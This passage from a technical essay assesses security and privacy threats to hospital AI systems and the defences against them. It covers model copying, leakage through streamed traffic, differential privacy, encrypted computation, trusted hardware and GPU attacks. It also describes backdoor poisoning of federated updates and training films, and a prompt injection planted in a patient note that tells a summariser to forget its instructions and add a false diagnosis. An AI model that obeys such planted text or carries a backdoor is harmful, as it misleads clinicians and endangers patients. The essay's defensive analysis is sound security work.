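If the attacker submits a film that is black except for one white pixel, the score equals that pixel's weight. After 50,176 such films the attacker has every weight. Rounding the reported probability makes this attack harder, because a typical weight of 0.01 moves the probability only from 50% to 50.25%, which a service that reports whole percentages would return as 50%. The attacker could get around this by changing many pixels at once, but would need more queries or a cleverer method.

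Deep networks are harder to copy with algebra, so the attacker instead collects the model's answers to many inputs and trains a new model to give the same ones. Developers use this method legitimately to make smaller models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, used CheXbert, a public model that marks 14 findings in radiology reports, to label 20,883 reports, and trained smaller models on its labels. The best of them agreed with CheXbert on new reports with an F1 score of 0.97, though agreement was easier to reach because the labels were very unbalanced. But about 20,000 queries is a modest number for a service that handles a busy hospital's reports.

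Copying costs the developer its investment, and an attacker can also use a good copy as the substitute model for crafting adversarial films. Limits on queries per account slow copying, but a large clinic's normal use may look much like an attacker's.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An outsider with no account can still learn something about a model's answers by watching its network traffic. Language models usually stream their answers, sending one or a few tokens at a time as soon as the model produces them. TLS hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. Longer words make larger encrypted records, so an answer produces a recognisable sequence of sizes and pauses.

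McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both of Microsoft, tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this sequence of packet sizes and timings reveals the subject of a conversation. They chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic, wrote 100 versions of the question, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

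The researchers measured the attacks' success by AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged). A perfect score is 100%. The best attack scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models, although the number given in the paper's text is 17. It was less successful against Amazon's and Google's models, with scores between 71% and 84%.

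The paper projects that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an eavesdropper could catch 5–20% of those conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. But the study had only 11,716 unrelated conversations per model. Even if none of them had triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, if an eavesdropper caught 20% of the target conversations, only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be about the topic. The paper also advises caution about the projection.

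OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Azure add a field of random text to each piece of the answer to disguise the piece's length. McDonald and Bar Or also tested two alternatives to this method.

| Countermeasure | Model tested | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
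| Random padding | GPT-4o-mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time (simulated) | GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets (simulated) | GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical. That may be right for an observer searching for one rare topic among millions of conversations, but 92.9% is still a high score. GPT-4o-mini was unusually hard to protect, and sending tokens in groups protected most of the other models tested much better.

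More recent work suggests that the problem persists where nobody has added a fix. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and tried to tell apart six kinds of request, such as summarising and writing code. Using only the traffic from the models' answers, they identified the kind of request correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They did not test the commercial providers' countermeasures.

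Bills can also reveal a little about what users ask, because some services send hard questions to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) reports that, after 20 requests, the number sent to the expensive model distinguished users who often asked medical questions from those who never did with an AUROC of 0.71, below the 0.75 threshold the study had set in advance.

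None of these experiments tried to identify a diagnosis. An eavesdropper on a hospital's connection already knows that the subject is medical, so the attack as tested would reveal little. The attack poses a greater risk to a patient who asks a chatbot about HIV over a shared network. The hospital can turn off streaming for the summariser and send the whole summary at once. The eavesdropper would then see only the summary's total length and how long it took, but the clinician would wait a few seconds longer for the first words.

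### Logs, test sets and deleted notes

Reading a prompt log takes no skill. The summariser's logs may contain the admission note, its summary and any older notes that the search retrieved. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in healthcare language models, tracing and debugging tools often keep raw prompts after a session ends. Notes saved for testing may also remain after the project ends.

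Dhiman recommends redacting prompt logs or turning them off. This conflicts with his advice that hospitals keep an audit trail detailed enough to reconstruct who saw which patient's data, including the prompts and retrieved text. A reasonable compromise is to keep a long-term log of record numbers and user accounts, and to store the text separately for a few days with much tighter access. Dhiman also advises listing logs, test sets and vector stores in the hospital's incident plan.

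Deleting a note may not remove its embedding. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 records into ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the team recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file on disk. The database had only marked them as deleted, to avoid rebuilding the index. Backups can preserve the embeddings even longer.

If the hospital encrypts a group of embeddings under its own key and later destroys that key, every copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if the key cannot be recovered. In one test, deleting keys from an ordinary SQLite database left parts of them recoverable from the file.

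### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main formal defence against leakage of training data. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

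A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest setting δ to 1/*n*² for *n* training records.

The definition limits membership inference. If *S* is the set of models for which the attacker's test returns "member", the chance of correctly flagging a member is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no attack can correctly flag more than about 2.7% of members.

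The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. For every record in a batch of about *B* records, the software calculates a separate gradient for the weights, $g_i$. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*, adds the gradients together and mixes in random noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert_2 / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

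The limit stops an unusual patient's data from changing the weights much more than anyone else's, and the noise hides the change that remains. Each training step leaks a little more, so the amount of noise, σ, has to be chosen based on the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch, as well as ε and δ.

*Fed-XLM-R* measures the loss in performance for a model that sorts mental health messages by urgency. In the table below, the middle column comes from the definition, ignoring δ, and the right-hand column comes from the experiment.

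| ε | Most members an attack could find with 1% false alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 80.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 92.0% |
| No differential privacy | 100% | 92% |

At ε = 10, the added noise does not reduce the model's performance here, but the formal privacy guarantee is so weak that it ensures almost no protection. Actual attacks usually succeed much less than the guarantee allows, so the noise may still be useful. A hospital would have to test that by attacking its own model, however, because the guarantee is too weak to establish it.

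Similar caution applies to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results on chest radiology reports. With ε = 10, their model scored an F1 of 0.89, and the same method without noise scored 0.90. Both versions trained only a small set of added weights. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 0.97, which is the fairer comparison for a hospital that could use either. The paper describes ε = 10 as a moderate privacy budget in its abstract but as a weak one in its methods section.

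*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, warns that the noise added for privacy may reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups, which an average can hide. Patients with rare conditions tend to produce large gradients, which the software shrinks, and there are few similar patients to make up the difference. These are also the patients an attacker could most easily recognise from a leaked record.

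The guarantee weakens for anyone with several records in the training set. If the guarantee applies to each film separately and a patient has 20 films, the factor for that patient is $e^{20\varepsilon}$, so a hospital should count all of a patient's films as one record. Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from learning that certain blood results suggest HIV and applying that pattern to someone who never mentioned having it. It protects only training data, so the notes that the summariser retrieves for a prompt reach the model without noise, and the model can repeat them word for word.

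## Does encrypting data during computation close the gap?

A retrieved note reaches the summariser as plaintext in the server's memory, where someone who controls the server could read it. Amanna and Shinde call this the "data-in-use" gap and describe it as "the primary enabler for a new generation of threats". Cryptography and special hardware can now close much of it, with a slowdown that ranges from a few percent of a server's speed to many minutes per prediction. But as explained in the section on adversarial inputs, an altered film still gets the same wrong answer if the computation is correct.

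### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts a film under a key that it never shares. The server runs the classifier on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer, which only the hospital can decrypt. The server's operator can't see the film or the prediction, and the hospital doesn't receive the model's weights.

Much of the work on neural networks uses CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (2017). In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair of values $(c_0, c_1)$ that satisfies

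$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + e \pmod q$$

Here *s* is the secret key, *m* is the number to hide, and Δ is a large scaling factor that turns decimals into whole numbers. Without the small random error *e*, an attacker who collected enough ciphertexts of known numbers could find *s* by solving linear equations. In the real scheme these values are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so one ciphertext can hold many numbers. A common setting allows 32,768, so a film of 224 × 224 pixels fits into two ciphertexts.

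Adding two ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers, along with their errors. Multiplication is messier:

$$(\Delta m_1 + e_1)(\Delta m_2 + e_2) = \Delta^2 m_1 m_2 + \Delta(m_1 e_2 + m_2 e_1) + e_1 e_2$$

The result contains the factor Δ twice, so the server divides by Δ to get back to the usual scale. Suppose Δ is 1,000, the hidden numbers are 0.5 and 0.3, and the errors are 2 and 1. The server is in effect multiplying 502 by 301, which gives 151,102. Dividing by Δ gives about 151, which the hospital decodes as 0.151 instead of 0.150. Real systems use a Δ of around 2^40, which makes the error tiny, but the error grows as the calculation goes on.

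Each division also shrinks the modulus *q* by a factor of Δ, so a ciphertext allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row. A deep network soon uses these up, and the server then has to run bootstrapping, a slow procedure that restores a larger modulus without decrypting the ciphertext.

Addition and multiplication are enough for the weighted sums in a neural network but not for its activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and the server can't tell which encrypted numbers are negative. Developers therefore replace activation functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For the logistic function in the linear pneumonia classifier, a simple choice is

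$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{4} - \frac{s^3}{48}$$

where *s* is now the classifier's score. For the clean film in the earlier example, with a score of −1.52, the polynomial gives 0.19, and the exact function gives 0.18. But for a score of 6 it gives a "probability" of −2.5. A polynomial works only over a limited range, so developers have to know in advance how large the numbers in each layer can get. A wider range or a closer fit takes more multiplications. (For a linear model the hospital could avoid the problem by decrypting the score and applying the logistic function itself. A deep network has activation functions throughout.)

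Computing on encrypted data is slow. *Low-Complexity Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) reports that a 20-layer network took about 38 minutes on one processor thread to classify a single 32 × 32 pixel picture, 4.7 times faster than an earlier implementation. The example hospital's films have 49 times as many pixels. In *THOR* (2025), Moon, Yoo and colleagues ran BERT-base on 128 tokens of text in about ten minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). BERT-base is a small model by current standards, and it classifies text but doesn't generate it. A summariser has to run its network again for each new token, though it can reuse some of the earlier work.

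Neither test used medical data, and better software and dedicated chips will bring the times down. Still, Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, seems right to class homomorphic encryption among "expensive, esoteric techniques". It might suit a small model that scores a few blood results overnight, but it isn't yet fast enough for a summariser that a clinician is waiting for.

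### Altered films under homomorphic encryption

Let Eval be the procedure that runs the classifier *f* on ciphertext. For an altered film,

$$\text{Dec}(\text{Eval}(f, \text{Enc}(x+\delta))) \approx f(x+\delta)$$

The encryption error and the polynomials make the result approximate, but neither does much to hinder an attacker. In the linear example, the attack raises the score from −1.52 to 0.45. The polynomial version then gives a probability of 0.61, the same as the ordinary version to two decimal places. With a deep network, an attack crafted on the original model might sometimes fail on the polynomial version, but an attacker who knows about the polynomials can calculate gradients through them instead.

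Encryption also prevents the server from screening films. The server could run a detector on the ciphertext, but the result would be encrypted too, and only the hospital could read it. An honest hospital could use the result as a warning about its own films, but an attacker submitting the films could ignore it. The server can still count queries per account, but it can't detect the near-identical films that someone would send to estimate the model's gradient.

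Homomorphic encryption makes one attack easier, which is tampering with the encrypted data. AES-GCM detects any change to a ciphertext, but CKKS has to allow changes because the server computes by making them. Someone who controls the server can therefore add δ to an encrypted film without decrypting it. In the linear example, the best δ depends only on the signs of the weights, which the server already has, so the attacker can choose it without seeing the film. The hospital would decrypt a wrong answer and have no way to tell. Preventing this requires a separate proof that the server ran the agreed calculation on the film it received, which adds more computation.

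Training on ciphertext wouldn't remove poisoned records either, and an outside auditor couldn't look at the films to find them.

### Multiparty computation

Multiparty computation avoids heavy arithmetic on ciphertext by splitting the data between servers run by parties that don't trust each other. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and the parties do all arithmetic modulo 1,000. The hospital picks a random number, say 731, and sends it to the first server. The hospital sends 469 to the second, because 731 + 469 = 1,200, which is 200 modulo 1,000. Each server holds a random number that, on its own, reveals nothing about the pixel.

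To multiply the pixel by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share. The first gets 193 and the second gets 407, which add up to 600. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a neural network needs an enormous number of these multiplications, so network traffic is usually the main bottleneck. The data stays private only if the servers don't collude, so a hospital that rented both from the same cloud provider would gain little protection.

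The servers reconstruct the same prediction a single server would have made, even if the film has been altered. As with homomorphic encryption, no server can see the film to inspect it.

### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Addition is the easiest operation for this kind of protocol, and federated learning needs only a sum. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server sends each hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains on its own films and sends back an update, which is the change it would make to every weight. The server averages the updates and starts the next round.

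The films stay on site, but the updates can reveal them. For the linear classifier, the update after one film is η(*y* − *p*)*x*, which is the film multiplied by a single number. A server that received this update could display the X-ray. Updates computed from many films are harder to separate into individual images, but they still leak information about the films.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) proposed a solution in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, for a single weight, with arithmetic modulo 100, hospitals A and B might share the mask 61, A and C the mask 28, and B and C the mask 85.

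| Hospital | True update | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 61 + 28 | 93 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 61 + 85 | 31 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 28 − 85 | 89 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 13 | The masks cancel | 13 |

The server learns only that the updates add up to 13. In practice, each pair of hospitals derives its masks from a Diffie–Hellman exchange like the one in TLS. The hospitals also hold shares of one another's secrets, so if one hospital drops out halfway through, the others can help the server remove the masks that hospital left behind.

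The protection is limited with so few participants. If A and B both give their updates to the server, it can subtract them from the sum to get C's. Even if everyone is honest, the sum contains information about patients, so some projects combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

### Poisoned updates behind the masks

Suppose someone at hospital C wants to plant a backdoor and sends an update of 60 instead of 2. After masking, the server receives 47 from C instead of 89. Both numbers look random. The sum rises from 13 to 71, which might be a sign that something is wrong, but the masked values don't reveal which hospital caused the change.

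The server divides the sum by the number of hospitals, so an attacker can send an oversized update like this, multiplying their change by the same number to cancel the division. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated this attack on image classification and word prediction in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). An attacker who took part in a single round could immediately bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. They also point out that secure aggregation stops the server from looking for abnormal updates.

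Without the masks, the server could use the median, which one extreme value barely changes. For updates of 4, 7 and 60, the median is 7. But the plain protocol gives the server only the sum, which isn't enough to calculate a median. Hospitals therefore have to choose between hiding their updates and letting the server check them, unless the protocol includes another kind of check.

Several teams have proposed ways to check updates while keeping them hidden. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) requires each participant to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is no larger than an agreed limit without revealing anything else about it. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) allows more general checks and drops updates that fail them. With 100 participants, a tenth of them malicious, it trained a classifier of handwritten digits as accurately as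 training without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. A clinical model with billions of weights would need far larger proofs.

An update within the size limit can also be dishonest. If the limit is 10, hospital C can't send 60, but it can send 10 every round. A technician who plants false films in C's archive doesn't need to tamper with the update, because C's software will compute it correctly from the false films and the proof will pass. Nobody outside C can inspect the films, since keeping them at C is the reason for using federated learning.

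### Trusted execution environments

Another option is to send the updates to a trusted execution environment. The code inside can read each update, reject suspicious ones, and release only the average. The same approach works for a classifier or a language model, because the code runs on plaintext and does not need polynomial approximations.

On current servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical machine with others. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that each virtual machine gets its own temporary key. An AES engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts them on the way back. An administrator who copies the memory, or an intruder who takes over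 the cloud's management software, gets ciphertext. Schneier says the design separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

The hospital still needs evidence that its data are going into such a machine and not an ordinary one. Attestation provides it:

1. The hospital or its vendor prepares the software and records a hash of it, called a measurement.
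2. The cloud starts the protected machine. The processor measures the software that actually loaded and signs a report with a key whose authenticity traces back to the chip maker.
3. The hospital's key management service checks the signature, the measurement and the firmware version.
4. If they match, the service sends the machine the key for the patient data. If not, the data stay encrypted.

This improves on ordinary key management, where any software with the right account permissions can have a file decrypted. But the measurement shows only which software started, so a model with a backdoor in its weights will still match if the hospital approved it.

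### Nvidia's GPU version and its cost

Large models run on GPUs, which for years had no such protection. Nvidia added it with its H100 generation. Gu and colleagues describe how the processor and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them, because an attacker could tap the connection. The GPU then decrypts the data and keeps them in its memory as plaintext, behind access controls that block the host machine. Nvidia left that memory unencrypted because it sits inside the same package as the GPU, and Nvidia assumed that nobody would open the package and probe the wiring.

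Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's system. Nvidia has published the driver code that runs in the operating system, but most of the rest is closed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu and colleagues. They had to piece together some details from patents and presentations, and these sources conflicted on which component produces the attestation report.

Encrypting data during computation reduces performance only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares a 397-billion-parameter language model on its B300 GPUs with and without this protection. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the input and the number of simultaneous requests. The headline figure of 98% of normal performance is a little high, since only 2 of the 14 settings reached it and the average loss was 3.9%. The results table also omits the delay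 before the first word, which a clinician would notice more than throughput. Even so, a 4% loss would probably be acceptable to a hospital that can afford to run the model.

The operator can still stop a protected machine at any time, because the design doesn't guarantee availability. Some information also escapes, because the operator can watch where the machine reads and writes in memory, though not what. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel's version of the technology, reports that the researchers traced these patterns to individual cache lines, blocks of memory that are typically 64 bytes. AMD considers such side channels outside the scope of its own technology's protections, and advises developers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets.

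### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* how to break the attestation that this protection depends on. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

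The recorded traffic is ciphertext, but Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same place gives the same ciphertext each time. An observer can't read a value in memory but can recognise when it is written to the same place again. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 MB, and Intel dropped the stronger encryption so that it could protect a terabyte.

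That was enough to recover a signing key. To make a signature, the processor picks a fresh secret number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the software first fills a table with small multiples of the point, and then works through *k* a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose an entry from the table. The team recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software filled the table. When the software later fetched an entry, they matched its ciphertext to their list and learned the corresponding bits of *k*. With all of *k*, simple algebra gives the private key *d*:

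$$d = \frac{\sigma k - h}{r} \pmod n$$

Here *r* and σ are the two halves of the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant of the curve. The calculation required only one signature.

The team needed control of the server's operating system as well as its hardware. Their equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also flushed the processor's caches to force the data out to memory.

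With the stolen key, the team could sign a report stating that any software they chose was running in a genuine Intel environment. They could also pass off a report from a GPU in another computer as one from their own. With both reports, they could run GPU workloads, including language model chat software, without any protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. If the example hospital's key service had received those reports, it would have sent the patient data key to an ordinary computer.

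AMD's processors were vulnerable too. The team extracted a signing key from a cryptographic library running inside a protected AMD machine, even with a newer feature switched on that was meant to hide ciphertext from the cloud's software.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. Schneier responds that physical access is "exactly the threat model" trusted execution environments are supposed to cover. Marketing has encouraged that belief. The month after TEE.fail, Amanna and Shinde described data in these environments as inaccessible to "even physical hardware attacks", and their design relies on AMD's SEV-SNP.

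The risk to a hospital depends largely on who runs the data centre, because the attacker has to open a server and compromise its operating system. That would be hard for a single employee at a large cloud provider but easy for a dishonest company that owns its machines. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research. Chuang and colleagues don't expect a fix for existing processors, because Intel told them that it can't change the memory encryption with an update. They recommend checking that the hardware is physically located in a trusted data centre, or accepting reports only from specific processors known to be there. With either measure, the hospital must again trust the cloud provider, at least to control physical access to the servers.

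### A software attack on AMD's version

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (a different Shinde, at ETH Zurich), describes an attack that breaks SEV-SNP using only software, without physical access to the machine. The attack changes how the processor routes traffic between its own components, which causes its security coprocessor to set up the protection incorrectly. The attacker can then read and change the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack requires control of the host machine, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect against an attacker who has that control.

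AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes what looks like the same flaw in some of its recent processors. Firmware fixes are available or on the way, which makes the flaw easier to address than TEE.fail. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so a hospital can refuse to release keys to machines that lack the fix.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks change data already in memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading the same rows repeatedly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, until some bits flip from 1 to 0 or the reverse. The attacker only needs permission to read their own rows, and the neighbouring rows may belong to someone else.

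Another program on the same GPU could alter the model a hospital is using after every check has passed. The hash of the stored weights would still match because the file on disk would be unchanged. Attestation might not reveal the change either, since according to Nvidia it typically happens only once, at startup.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained access to all of a GPU's memory by flipping a few bits in its page tables, which record who may use which part of memory. On an RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and some clouds, they stole cryptographic keys and language model weights. They also changed a single branch in a widely used Nvidia mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0%. They then used their access to the GPU to take over the host computer. The whole takeover takes under 20 seconds, according to the University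 of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

A clinic would soon stop using a model with 0% accuracy, but someone who can rewrite any part of the GPU's memory could presumably make a subtler change, such as replacing the model's weights with ones that contain a backdoor.

In that attack, the team assumed that error-correcting memory was off. Error correction stores extra bits with each small block of data, which let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. It uses some memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. The team found two cloud providers that left it off by default. Nvidia advised turning it on.

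In September 2026 the same group showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that this isn't enough. They read the critical rows more intensively and used decoy rows to divert the chip's built-in defence. This produced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, at least 500 times as many as reported for earlier GPU attacks. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Three can go undetected by error correction. Two trigger an error that shuts down the GPU, but on the A6000 the shutdown came about 10 milliseconds late. The team needed less than one millisecond to take over a host without an IOMMU, a common safeguard that restricts the GPU's access to the main memory. Using a triple flip, they took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The attack required four days of preparation on the particular card, then took under two minutes.

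Whether a hospital is exposed depends largely on which GPU it rents.

| GPU | Memory type | Result in the GPUThor tests |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Bit flips; host takeover with error correction on |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Bit flips; tested only with error correction off |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| H100, H200, B200, B300 | Newer HBM | Not tested |

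NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* includes the H100, H200, B200 and B300 among the GPUs that support protected containers, but none of the four cards with bit flips. So a hospital that uses NVIDIA's protected mode isn't known to be exposed, but one that runs a small classifier on a cheaper workstation card may be. Finding no flips on a card is only moderately reassuring, because a different access pattern might cause them. Tom's Hardware reports that two other attacks from 2026, GeForge and GDDRHammer, affected most of the 25 GDDR6 cards their developers tested, but not cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

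OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for research, reports that Nvidia currently advises operators to turn on error correction and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data centre GPUs where security matters most. Nvidia says the IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host, which is true of the double-flip attack but seems optimistic for the triple-flip one. An attacker also has to run their own code on the GPU. Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers off it, but a malicious program that hospital staff downloaded would still have access.

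### The instruction in the patient's notes

Amanna and Shinde argue that plaintext in memory is the primary enabler of the newer threats, a claim that would remain open to question even if trusted execution environments were perfect. They give three reasons: insiders can read patient data from memory, thieves can take the model from it, and an attacker with access to the infrastructure could rewrite a prompt there after the application's filters have checked it. Memory encryption addresses all three threats, within the limits above.

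But Amanna and Shinde's own example of a prompt injection works differently. An attacker writes an instruction in a patient's notes, telling the model to forget its previous instructions and add that the patient shows strong signs of "condition X". When another clinician later asks for a summary, the model includes the false statement. Amanna and Shinde call this an exploitation of the AI's logic, not a network intrusion or a credential compromise.

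Their proposed architecture has four layers of protection, and the planted instruction gets through all of them. The identity check passes because the clinician is genuine. Attestation passes because the right software is running on the right hardware. The storage service correctly decrypts the note for the protected machine, where the model reads the instruction. An output filter then scans the summary for identifying details that shouldn't be in it, but "strong indicators for condition X" contains none. The audit log records a normal request. When the paper revisits its case studies to show how the architecture would have helped, it covers the Change Healthcare attack and two other large data breaches, but not the planted instruction.

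The paper also says that plaintext in memory exposes a model to theft through "inversion or extraction", but those terms usually refer to attacks that use a model's answers and need no access to memory.

| Attack | Does the attacker need access to memory? | Does a working trusted execution environment stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading patient data or weights from memory | Yes | Yes |
| Changing a prompt in memory | Yes | Yes |
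| Copying a model through its answers | No | No |
| Planting an instruction in a note | No | No |
| Altering a film before upload | No | No |
| Adding false records to the training data | No | No |

The claim holds for the first two rows, which describe attacks by people who already control part of the cloud. Those attacks are worth preventing, especially for a hospital that doesn't fully trust its provider. Protected hardware doesn't stop the other attacks, which need only an account or a way to get something into the record.

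One advantage of trusted execution environments over homomorphic encryption is that the software inside can read the note. The hospital can therefore run a filter next to the model and use attestation to confirm that the approved filter was loaded, though the filter would still have to recognise the instruction.

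## What protects a model's behaviour where encryption does not?

No filter will recognise every planted instruction, so a hospital needs defences at several points, from the origin of its data and models to the clinician who acts on the output. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose such a framework for language models, with one set of checks before clinical use and another during it. They call it conceptual and say it still needs validation in real health systems.

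### Signatures on films, datasets and model files

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, lets a scanner sign each image using a method set out in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026). The scanner's software signs a hash of selected parts of the file with an RSA key and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner. It can also add a certified timestamp. A technician or physician who approves the image can request a second signature, which, according to NEMA, shows that the pixels are the ones they saw.

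One signature can also cover a whole dataset. The curator hashes every film together with its label, lists the hashes in a file and signs the list. A vendor can sign a model file in the same way.

Suppose the example archive contains a film that shows pneumonia but has a white square in the corner and is labelled "normal". A technician added the square on the scanner's workstation before the software signed the film, and an annotator chose the label. Every signature on this record can still be valid.

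| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's, on the film | The pixels haven't changed since the workstation signed them | That the square was in the original exposure |
| Radiologist's, on approval | The pixels are the ones the radiologist saw | That the radiologist noticed the square |
| Curator's, on the dataset | Nobody has changed a film or label since the curator signed | That "normal" is the right label |
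| Vendor's, on the model | The weights are the ones the vendor released | That training left no backdoor in them |

NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) doesn't require manufacturers to support the scanner's signature. A receiving system that claims to support signatures has to check them only "wherever possible", under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022). The 2026 edition still allows MD5, an old hash function for which anyone can now make two files with the same hash. Someone who prepared two such images before signing could swap them afterwards, so a hospital should set its scanners to use SHA-256 or stronger.

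In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed slow adoption to the lack of a shared system for verifying who owns each key. The DICOM standard still leaves decisions about certificates to each site, so a hospital can place little trust in a signature from an outside clinic until it has decided which certificates to accept.

Provenance records supplement signatures with a history of the model and its training data. Goh and colleagues want developers who fine-tune on patients' notes to document which systems and periods the notes came from, and vendors to document every change to the base model. The hospital's IT security team would check these records before deployment. A dishonest vendor can sign a false history, but if an audit finds poisoning, an accurate record narrows the search for its source.

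### Filters for poisoned training data

For medical imaging models, Abtahi and colleagues recommend input checks and spectral signatures, a statistical filter, as the primary defence. They give no detection rates. The filter depends on the poisoned images sharing a feature that the model has learned to detect.

The hospital first trains a model on the suspect archive. For each film labelled "normal", it records the values in the network's last hidden layer as a vector $h_i$. It then finds the direction *v* along which these vectors vary most, and scores each film by how far it lies from the average $\bar h$ in that direction:

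$$\text{score}_i = \left((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The hospital discards the films with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the white square pushes all the poisoned films in the same direction and far enough to determine *v*.

As a rough calculation, poisoned films that make up a share *q* of the class and lie a distance *D* from the clean ones add *q*(1 − *q*)*D*² to the variance. They stand out only if this exceeds the clean films' own variance, σ². For 250 poisoned films, *D* must be more than about 6σ among 9,500 clean films and more than about 62σ among 950,000. Poison is therefore harder to find in a large archive, whether by this filter or by random audit.

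Running the filter separately on each account's uploads restores much of its power. If the technician's account supplied 19,000 clean "normal" films and all 250 poisoned ones, the threshold falls to about 9σ.

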